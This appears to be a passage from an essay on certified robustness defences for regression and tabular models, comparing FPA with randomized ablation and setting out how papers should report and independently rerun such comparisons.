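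Training a model to minimise the average error in dollars gives expensive houses more weight than the 15% tolerance does, while training it to predict the logarithm of the price gives equal percentage errors equal weight, whatever the price. Either choice is compatible with the certificate, because the median of the logarithms is the logarithm of the median (for an odd number of estimates). An author who tries both for the new method should also try both for the competitor.

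The envelopes for Weather and Ames also include the advantage of FPA's boosted trees over RA's linear models. This advantage is small at attack size 0, where using five linear models would reduce FPA's lead over RA's best accuracy from 17.4 to 14.8 points on Ames and from 8.7 to 6.8 on Weather. The trees probably account for more of the lead at larger attack sizes, because they help more when FPA uses more models. A paper can compare the defences using the best permitted model for each, to show which one a user should choose, and then using the same model for both, to show how much of the difference comes from the defence itself.

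### Other certificates for regression

RA and FPA certify a number by taking the median of many estimates. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) had already used a median with randomized smoothing to certify the position of objects in photographs. This method, called median smoothing, fixes the attack size first and then calculates how far the prediction could move.

The simplest smoothing method for regression predicts the mean of the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input. Its certificate must allow for an attack that makes some outputs as extreme as the model can produce. For example, suppose a model can output any temperature from −44°C to 54°C, the range of the Weather test data, and its mean output on one input is 15°C. For an attack as large as the noise level, the certificate guarantees only that the mean stays between about −22°C and 44°C, even if all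 the outputs were close to 15°C.

Chiang and colleagues show that the median avoids this. Under an attack of size ε, the median stays between two percentiles of the outputs on the unattacked input:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

When ε equals σ, these are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. If the outputs are normally distributed around 15°C with a standard deviation of 1°C, the median must stay between 14°C and 16°C. The bound now depends on how closely the outputs cluster around the median, not on the model's most extreme possible output.

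Hammoudeh and Lowd note that their approach works almost the same way for a smoothing method such as RA. An author can convert one form into the other by increasing ε until one of the percentiles leaves the tolerated range.

A later group of methods, including α-smoothing and RS-Reg, uses probabilistic acceptance regions. The defender chooses a range of acceptable outputs, estimates the share of noisy copies of the input for which the original model's output is in that range, and derives a radius from that share. Zhang and Frank object that these methods centre the range on the original model's output, although the smoothed model is the one in use. They add that recording only whether each output is in the range discards information about how the outputs change with the input.

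Their own certificate, from July 2026, guarantees that the smoothed prediction stays within ε of its value on the unattacked input. It uses the mean of the outputs, but limits what an attack can do by measuring their variance C. In its simplest form, the certified radius is

R = σ · √(ln(1 + ε²/C)).

If the outputs have a standard deviation of 2°C, the tolerance is 3°C and σ is 1, the radius is 1.09. Zhang and Frank then add the gradient, which measures how steeply the smoothed prediction changes with the input. A gradient of zero raises the radius to 1.25, and a gradient of 2°C per unit of distance raises it to 1.5, because a constant slope then explains all of the variation, which rules out a sudden jump. They report much larger certificates with the gradient than with α-smoothing on the task of predicting how far a handwritten digit has been rotated.

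A certificate centred on the prediction is practical because a user can compute it without knowing the true answer, but it does not show that the prediction is correct. The constant predictor would get an unlimited radius on every test case, including the 78% of Weather cases where it is wrong by more than 3°C.

| Certificate | Attack size measured by | What the prediction stays close to |
|---|---|---|
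| FPA and RA with a tolerance | number of altered features | the true value |
| Median smoothing | distance | its own value without an attack |
| α-smoothing and RS-Reg | distance | the original model's output |
| Zhang and Frank's certificate | distance | its own value without an attack |

Scores from different rows of the table are not directly comparable, but some can be converted. Suppose the true temperature is 15°C, the prediction is 14°C and the tolerance around the truth is 3°C. If a certificate guarantees that the prediction moves by at most 2°C, the prediction will stay between 12°C and 16°C, which is within the tolerance. An author can subtract each prediction's error from the tolerance, certify that the prediction moves by no more than the remainder, and count the case as failed if nothing remains. This slightly understates the method's robustness, since the prediction in the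 example could safely rise by 4°C.

A certified distance can be converted into a certified number of features, but not the reverse. If every feature runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker cannot leave that range, altering k features moves the input by at most √k. A radius of 1.5 therefore covers changes to any two features, because √2 is about 1.41. A certificate for two features gives no guarantee against an attack that changes all 128 slightly, however short the distance.

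### When the guarantees differ

FPA's and RA's guarantees are both measured by the number of altered features, but FPA's is stronger because it is exact and also covers changes to the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd conclude that FPA solves a harder task and therefore performs better when the two methods have equal certified accuracy.

The difference in certainty is negligible, at about 0.01 percentage points of RA's score on Weather. The difference in coverage matters more, but only to users whose training data an attacker can alter. RA offers them no guarantee, so FPA is the better choice at any attack size where it certifies more than the constant predictor. For users whose training data are secure, tied scores favour neither method, and FPA's much faster certification may be the reason to choose it.

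FPA's score may also understate how well it resists changes to the test input alone, because of the unit-cost assumption. A defender who has the trained model could sometimes prove that no value of a given feature would move the model's estimate out of bounds. This check might give larger certificates against test-time attacks, but Hammoudeh and Lowd report no such experiment.

Unequal guarantees can have a large effect on a comparison. On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd compared FPA with defences against patch attacks, in which all the altered pixels lie in one small block. For rectangles of 24 pixels, a defence called (de)randomized smoothing certified between 0% and 72.7% of the images, depending on the rectangle's shape. FPA certified 41.6% against changes to any 24 pixels in the image. The specialised defence might be preferable when the patch's shape is known but could give no protection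 when it isn't, so a single ranking of the two is meaningless unless it specifies the attack.

For similar reasons, an author should not average percentage scores over classification and regression tasks. FPA's largest leads on the four envelopes are 6.5, 12.7, 21.9 and 17.4 points, which average 14.6. But two of these leads depend on tolerances the researchers chose, and one is a lead in ordinary accuracy. The average also gives 293 houses the same weight as 531,720 temperature readings. The constant predictor's score ranges from 10% on CIFAR-10 to 31.4% on Ames, so the same certified accuracy represents a different achievement on each dataset.

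Medians are no easier to combine. Thirteen pixels are 1.3% of a CIFAR-10 image, while four features are 3.1% of a row in Weather. A change from 1 to 4 also looks like a fourfold improvement partly because the numbers are so small. Reporting each dataset separately, with its own constant predictor, avoids these problems.

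## What the paper should report, and when outsiders should run the comparison

Readers can judge a certified score only if they know how the author chose its settings, and many papers do not report this. Three leading political-science journals published 64 papers using machine learning between January 2016 and October 2021. Of these, 36 gave no hyperparameter values in the paper or its appendix, 15 gave the values without explaining how the authors had found them, and only 13 gave a full account. Some of the missing values may be in the papers' code, but reviewers seldom look there. Of the 2018 language-processing papers that Dodge and colleagues examined, only one in ten gave the number of settings tried.

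Both counts are several years old, and neither covers certified defences. Gundersen and colleagues report that by 2023 most top AI conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, had introduced reproducibility checklists. Newer papers may therefore disclose more, but how much this helps a comparison depends on which details the checklist covers.

### What a general checklist covers

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 items that a paper should report, agreed by 19 researchers from several fields. The items include links to the exact versions of the data and code, a description of the computers used, and a script that produces every result. They also include how the authors transformed the data and divided it for training and testing, which models they trained, and why they chose those types. Reporting these items for RA on Weather and Ames would show that the columns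 were rescaled and the models were linear.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote their checklist for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as how well anyone can predict children's life outcomes. Papers that propose new methods are outside its scope, although they say that parts of it may still help. One useful part is the first item, which covers the population the claim is about. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an earlier checklist, used at NeurIPS in 2020, had no such item, because research on methods often aims only to improve a benchmark score. A claim that FPA is better than RA on tabular data in general would rest on two tables, and the authors would have to state under this item whether they are claiming that much.

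When a paper tests a competitor on new data, it should report some details that a general checklist is unlikely to cover and that even a thorough description of every model can omit. It should state whether the authors first reproduced a result published by the competitor's inventors, how many settings they tried for the competitor and for their own method, and whether they used the same data to choose both.

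### A reporting table, filled in for RA and FPA

The table below answers these questions for both methods on Weather and Ames. "Not stated" means that Hammoudeh and Lowd do not give the item where they describe their experimental setup. Their published code may contain some of the missing values.

| Item | RA (competitor) | FPA (new method) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the code | Levine and Feizi's published code for images; not stated for the tables | their own, published |
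| Rerun on an original dataset | CIFAR-10 and MNIST; best medians match | does not apply |
| Robustness settings tried | e from 1 to 65 on Weather and 5 to 70 on Ames | T from 1 to 127 on Weather and 1 to 101 on Ames |
| Training settings tried | learning rates 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001; epochs not stated | not stated |
| Number of trials for the training settings | not stated | not stated |
| Data used to choose the robustness setting | validation data | validation data |
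| Data used to choose the training settings | not stated | not stated |
| Chosen robustness setting | e = 45 on Weather, 60 on Ames | T = 21 on both |
| Chosen training settings | not stated | full list |
| Model type | linear | boosted trees, with linear models as a check |
| Scores at every robustness setting | yes | yes |
| Scores at every training setting | best only | best only |

The robustness settings of both methods are well documented, but their training settings are thinly documented. One sentence could fill most of the gaps for RA, such as "We trained RA at each e with three learning rates and with 10, 30 and 100 epochs, and chose among the nine combinations by certified accuracy at attack size 1 on a tenth of the training rows." For the 15 values of e in the main Weather results, this would produce 135 scores, which would fit on a page or two of an appendix.

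With those scores, a reader could check whether the search was wide enough without training another model.

Authors should also publish the results for individual test cases, so that others can recompute certified accuracy or estimate the selection bias. For RA on Ames, these would be the share of partial copies within each of the two price bounds, for each of 293 houses at each of 11 values of e, or 6,446 numbers. Authors rarely publish such results. Gundersen and colleagues cite a survey in which only 4% of AI studies shared the outputs of their experiments.

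### Code that regenerates the table

Even a complete reporting table can contain mistakes that only the code would reveal. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, looked for biostatistics papers whose published code would reproduce their results without errors, and stopped once they had two for each of two tasks. Most of the papers they considered were unsuitable. Often the authors had released software for using their method but not the code for their comparison; other times the link was dead or a data file was missing.

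Running the code for one of those four papers revealed an error that was not apparent from the text. The paper measured accuracy by AUC, which is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing. A default option in the software replaced some scores with one minus the correct value, so a competitor that had done worse than guessing could appear to have done well. The error affected only the competitors' scores, and correcting it increased the new method's lead, so the researchers would have had every reason to fix it if they had noticed it.

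The competitors in these papers also differed from what their names suggested. One paper listed the standard method edgeR as a competitor in all its experiments but used three different versions, two of which most users would not recognise as edgeR. This was partly because the standard version does not run on data with a single sample per group. Similarly, RA on Weather uses a linear model instead of the original neural network. An author who makes such a change should give the adapted version its own name in the results table, such as "RA, linear".

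### Why disclosure may not be enough

With full disclosure, readers would know that Hammoudeh and Lowd tried three learning rates, but not what a fourth would have achieved. People who gain if the competitor loses would still decide when to stop searching. Some statisticians therefore argue that the most trustworthy comparisons are neutral, meaning that the people who run them have no method of their own in the comparison.

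Nießl and colleagues summarise the evidence for this view. One of them, Anne-Laure Boulesteix, has long criticised how authors evaluate their own methods. Papers that propose a method almost always report that it beats the existing ones, and journals and reviewers expect them to. This is only grounds for suspicion, because steady scientific progress would produce the same pattern. Buchka and colleagues provide better evidence. They surveyed methods for preparing a type of molecular data and found that methods looked better in the papers that introduced them than in later, more neutral papers. In several experiments, researchers acted as authors who wanted a good result, and found it fairly easy to make a method look better than it was.

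Even an honest author can do this, because when several choices seem defensible, an author tends to find good reasons for the one that gives the hoped-for result. If authors register the study design before running anything, they can't drop an inconvenient dataset or measure without readers being able to notice. But they can still register datasets that suit their method, or a plan that leaves the competitor at its defaults.

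A competitor without published settings leaves more room for this than most. To run RA on tabular data, someone had to choose the model type, the encoding of hidden columns, the scaling and every search range, each with several reasonable options.

### Testing methods on each other's designs

Nießl and colleagues swapped the designs of published studies to see how far a method's success depends on who designed the test. They reproduced the results of two papers that proposed methods for the same task, then tested each method using the other paper's datasets, competitors and measures of success. They had no stake in any of the methods and had not designed either test.

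Their first task was to sort cancer patients into subtypes using three kinds of molecular measurements. One method, PINSPlus, had been tested by its inventors on 34 datasets against three competitors. They counted the datasets on which survival differed significantly between the subtypes. The other method, NEMO, had been tested by its inventors on ten datasets against nine competitors. They also checked whether the subtypes differed in clinical features such as the spread of the tumour.

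The second task was to find genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. Both papers relied mainly on simulated data for this task, with 15 settings in the SFMEB paper and 24 in the MBCdeg paper.

| Method | On its own paper's design | On the other paper's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | clearly the best of four | sixth of eight by average strength of the survival differences |
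| NEMO | best on most measures | best of four |
| SFMEB | best in 13 of 15 settings | worst in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | good, except in some settings where most genes differ | worst in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did worse on the other paper's design. SFMEB's results were more mixed than they appear in the table, because it was clearly the best method in five of the seven settings where it did not come last.

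Nießl and colleagues then changed the datasets, competitors and measures separately, and found that the datasets mattered most. PINSPlus always ranked first on survival with its own datasets, even against NEMO's competitors, but it was among the worst with NEMO's datasets.

This is surprising because the two papers used the same public archive, and all ten of NEMO's cancer types were among the 34 used for PINSPlus. On its own paper's version of those ten datasets, PINSPlus found significant differences in nine. The two teams differed mainly in how they prepared the data. For colon cancer, both had 220 patients, but the PINSPlus team kept 374,946 DNA methylation measurements, while the NEMO team kept the 5,000 that varied most. Preparation steps that look routine can therefore decide which method wins, which is a reason to report the rescaling of RA's columns.

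In papers on cancer subtypes, two independent teams compared their methods with the same competitor, SNF. One team ran it for 10 iterations with at most five clusters, and the other for 30 iterations with at most 15. In the experiment, the two versions often gave very different results on the same dataset, although neither was better overall. If each team had published only its own SNF score, readers could not have known how much the score depended on that team's settings.

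### What the drop in performance shows

The authors' stake is only one possible cause of the drop. Nießl and colleagues do not assume that any of the four teams adjusted its study design to make its method look better, although they cannot rule it out. A method can also come to fit its test data through ordinary development, because its inventors keep the changes that raise scores on the datasets they test on.

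Other explanations do not involve bias. Nießl and colleagues were not experts in the methods and mostly kept the original settings, while the inventors of PINSPlus might have normalised NEMO's data first. Some methods also have strengths that the other paper's study design did not test. For example, SFMEB does not need normalised data, which helps when normalisation is likely to go wrong, but the simulations in the MBCdeg paper included no such cases.

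Some decline is likely even if every author is neutral and every user is an expert. Researchers tend to publish a method after it does well on some dataset, and part of that success is luck that will not recur on another. Nießl and colleagues acknowledge that four methods are too few to estimate how large any of these effects is. The four papers were also unusual in having working code, so their authors may have been more careful than most.

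NEMO, the method that held up, had the most independent test design. Its inventors published a general benchmark of existing methods in 2018 and later added NEMO's results to it, so they could not adjust the competitors' scores afterwards. One example proves little, but any author can do the same by adopting a test design that someone else has already set.

Hammoudeh and Lowd did this for half of their comparison. For the image datasets, they followed Levine and Feizi's evaluation of RA, with the same data and the same two main scores. Weather and Ames came from their own earlier work. On average, FPA's largest leads in certified accuracy are smaller on the image datasets than on Weather and Ames. The use of boosted trees instead of linear models may explain this just as well as the choice of datasets, but the image results are the more independent evidence that FPA is better.

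### What neutral studies cost

By the time a neutral study appears, researchers may have moved on to newer methods. The 2018 benchmark behind NEMO included PINS because its successor, PINSPlus, did not exist yet. Delay also makes old methods harder to run. Nießl and colleagues had to drop two of NEMO's nine competitors, one because its code was available only on request and its public web version was offline, and the other because they could not work out the commands it needed.

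The work also takes a lot of computation, as the retuning of certified training methods in *CTBENCH* showed, and it earns less credit than a new method. Gundersen and colleagues mention efforts to encourage it, including challenges at ICLR and NeurIPS that invite outsiders to confirm published findings, and registered reports, which the journal *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* has introduced. Reviewers of a registered report assess the design before the results exist, so a study that finds no difference is as likely to be published as one that overturns a ranking.

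Lack of expertise is a more serious objection because it affects whether the result is right. Outsiders with no motive to tune a method badly can still do so because they don't know it well enough. Two of the competitors in the PINSPlus paper require users to choose the number of clusters by looking at plots, and Nießl and colleagues could not always tell what the original team would have chosen. The under-tuning of SABR in *CTBENCH* is another example.

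Nießl and colleagues reply that performance in the hands of non-experts may be more important to measure, since most users are not experts. This is a good argument for a study that advises users, but a weaker one for a study comparing the ideas behind two defences, because a poor learning rate can make the better idea score worse. A neutral study can serve both purposes by reporting each method's score before and after its inventors have had a chance to correct the settings.

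### Asking the competitor's own authors

Inventors can contribute to a comparison in several ways. Nießl and colleagues cite one study in which the inventors of every method were co-authors, and another in which the inventors were asked to check that their methods had been implemented correctly. In public competitions such as the DREAM challenges in biology, each team runs its own method on data that the organisers supply.

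Hammoudeh and Lowd compared FPA with BagCert, a defence against patch attacks, using CIFAR-10 results that its inventors, Metzen and Yatsura, sent them by personal correspondence. BagCert has no public code, and Metzen and Yatsura said they did not plan to release any. For rectangular patches of 24 pixels, BagCert certified between 43.1% and 60.2% of the images, depending on the shape of the rectangle, and FPA certified 41.6%.

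Nobody could accuse Hammoudeh and Lowd of tuning BagCert badly, but neither they nor their readers could rerun it, and they could not measure its certification time. A competitor's inventors also have a stake in the result and may over-tune their method to the test data. The result therefore safely supports Hammoudeh and Lowd's modest claim that FPA is competitive with specialised defences, but it is weaker evidence that BagCert is the better defence against patches.

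For RA on Weather, the code was available and only the settings were missing, so a smaller request would have been enough. An author could follow these steps:

1. Send the competitor's inventors the training data, a description of the task and the score to be compared, but keep the test data back.
2. Ask which type of model they would use and what ranges they would search.
3. Run that search and show them the validation scores.
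4. Let them suggest one round of changes, and then measure the test score once.
5. Report what they recommended, or that they did not reply.

The inventors cannot tune on the test data because they never see them. The exchange may take a few weeks, but it could have settled whether RA should have used a neural network instead of a linear model. If the inventors do not reply, the author has lost little and can still tune the competitor as thoroughly as possible.

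Asking inventors for advice works for one or two competitors but not for twenty, and inventors who have moved to other work may not answer. Their advice may also be no better than anyone else's on an unfamiliar type of data. The author should therefore add the inventors' suggestions to the search instead of limiting the search to those suggestions.

### When an outside comparison is worth the cost

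If the new method has a large lead over a competitor that the author tuned generously, and the paper reports the whole search, a rerun by outsiders is unlikely to change the winner. Outsiders can add more when the lead is small, the competitor had no published settings, or many people will rely on the ranking. How many people rely on it usually becomes clear only after some years, when other papers have started to copy the scores.

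On Ames, FPA and RA differ by a few houses, so rerunning both on the same 293 test houses would mostly measure the same noise again, whoever did it. On Weather, the main open question is how well RA would do with a neural network. One interested researcher could answer it without a full neutral study.

Outsiders would make better use of their time by testing a general claim about tabular data. When Nießl and colleagues swapped study designs, the datasets mattered most, so testing more tables would probably be more informative than trying more learning rates on Weather. The outsiders could choose ten tables by a rule fixed in advance, ask the inventors of both defences for advice on settings, and tune both on validation data. At RA's speed on Weather, its final certification of 1,000 test cases per table would take about 52 minutes for all ten. Most of the work would be preparing the tables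 in a way that favours neither defence.
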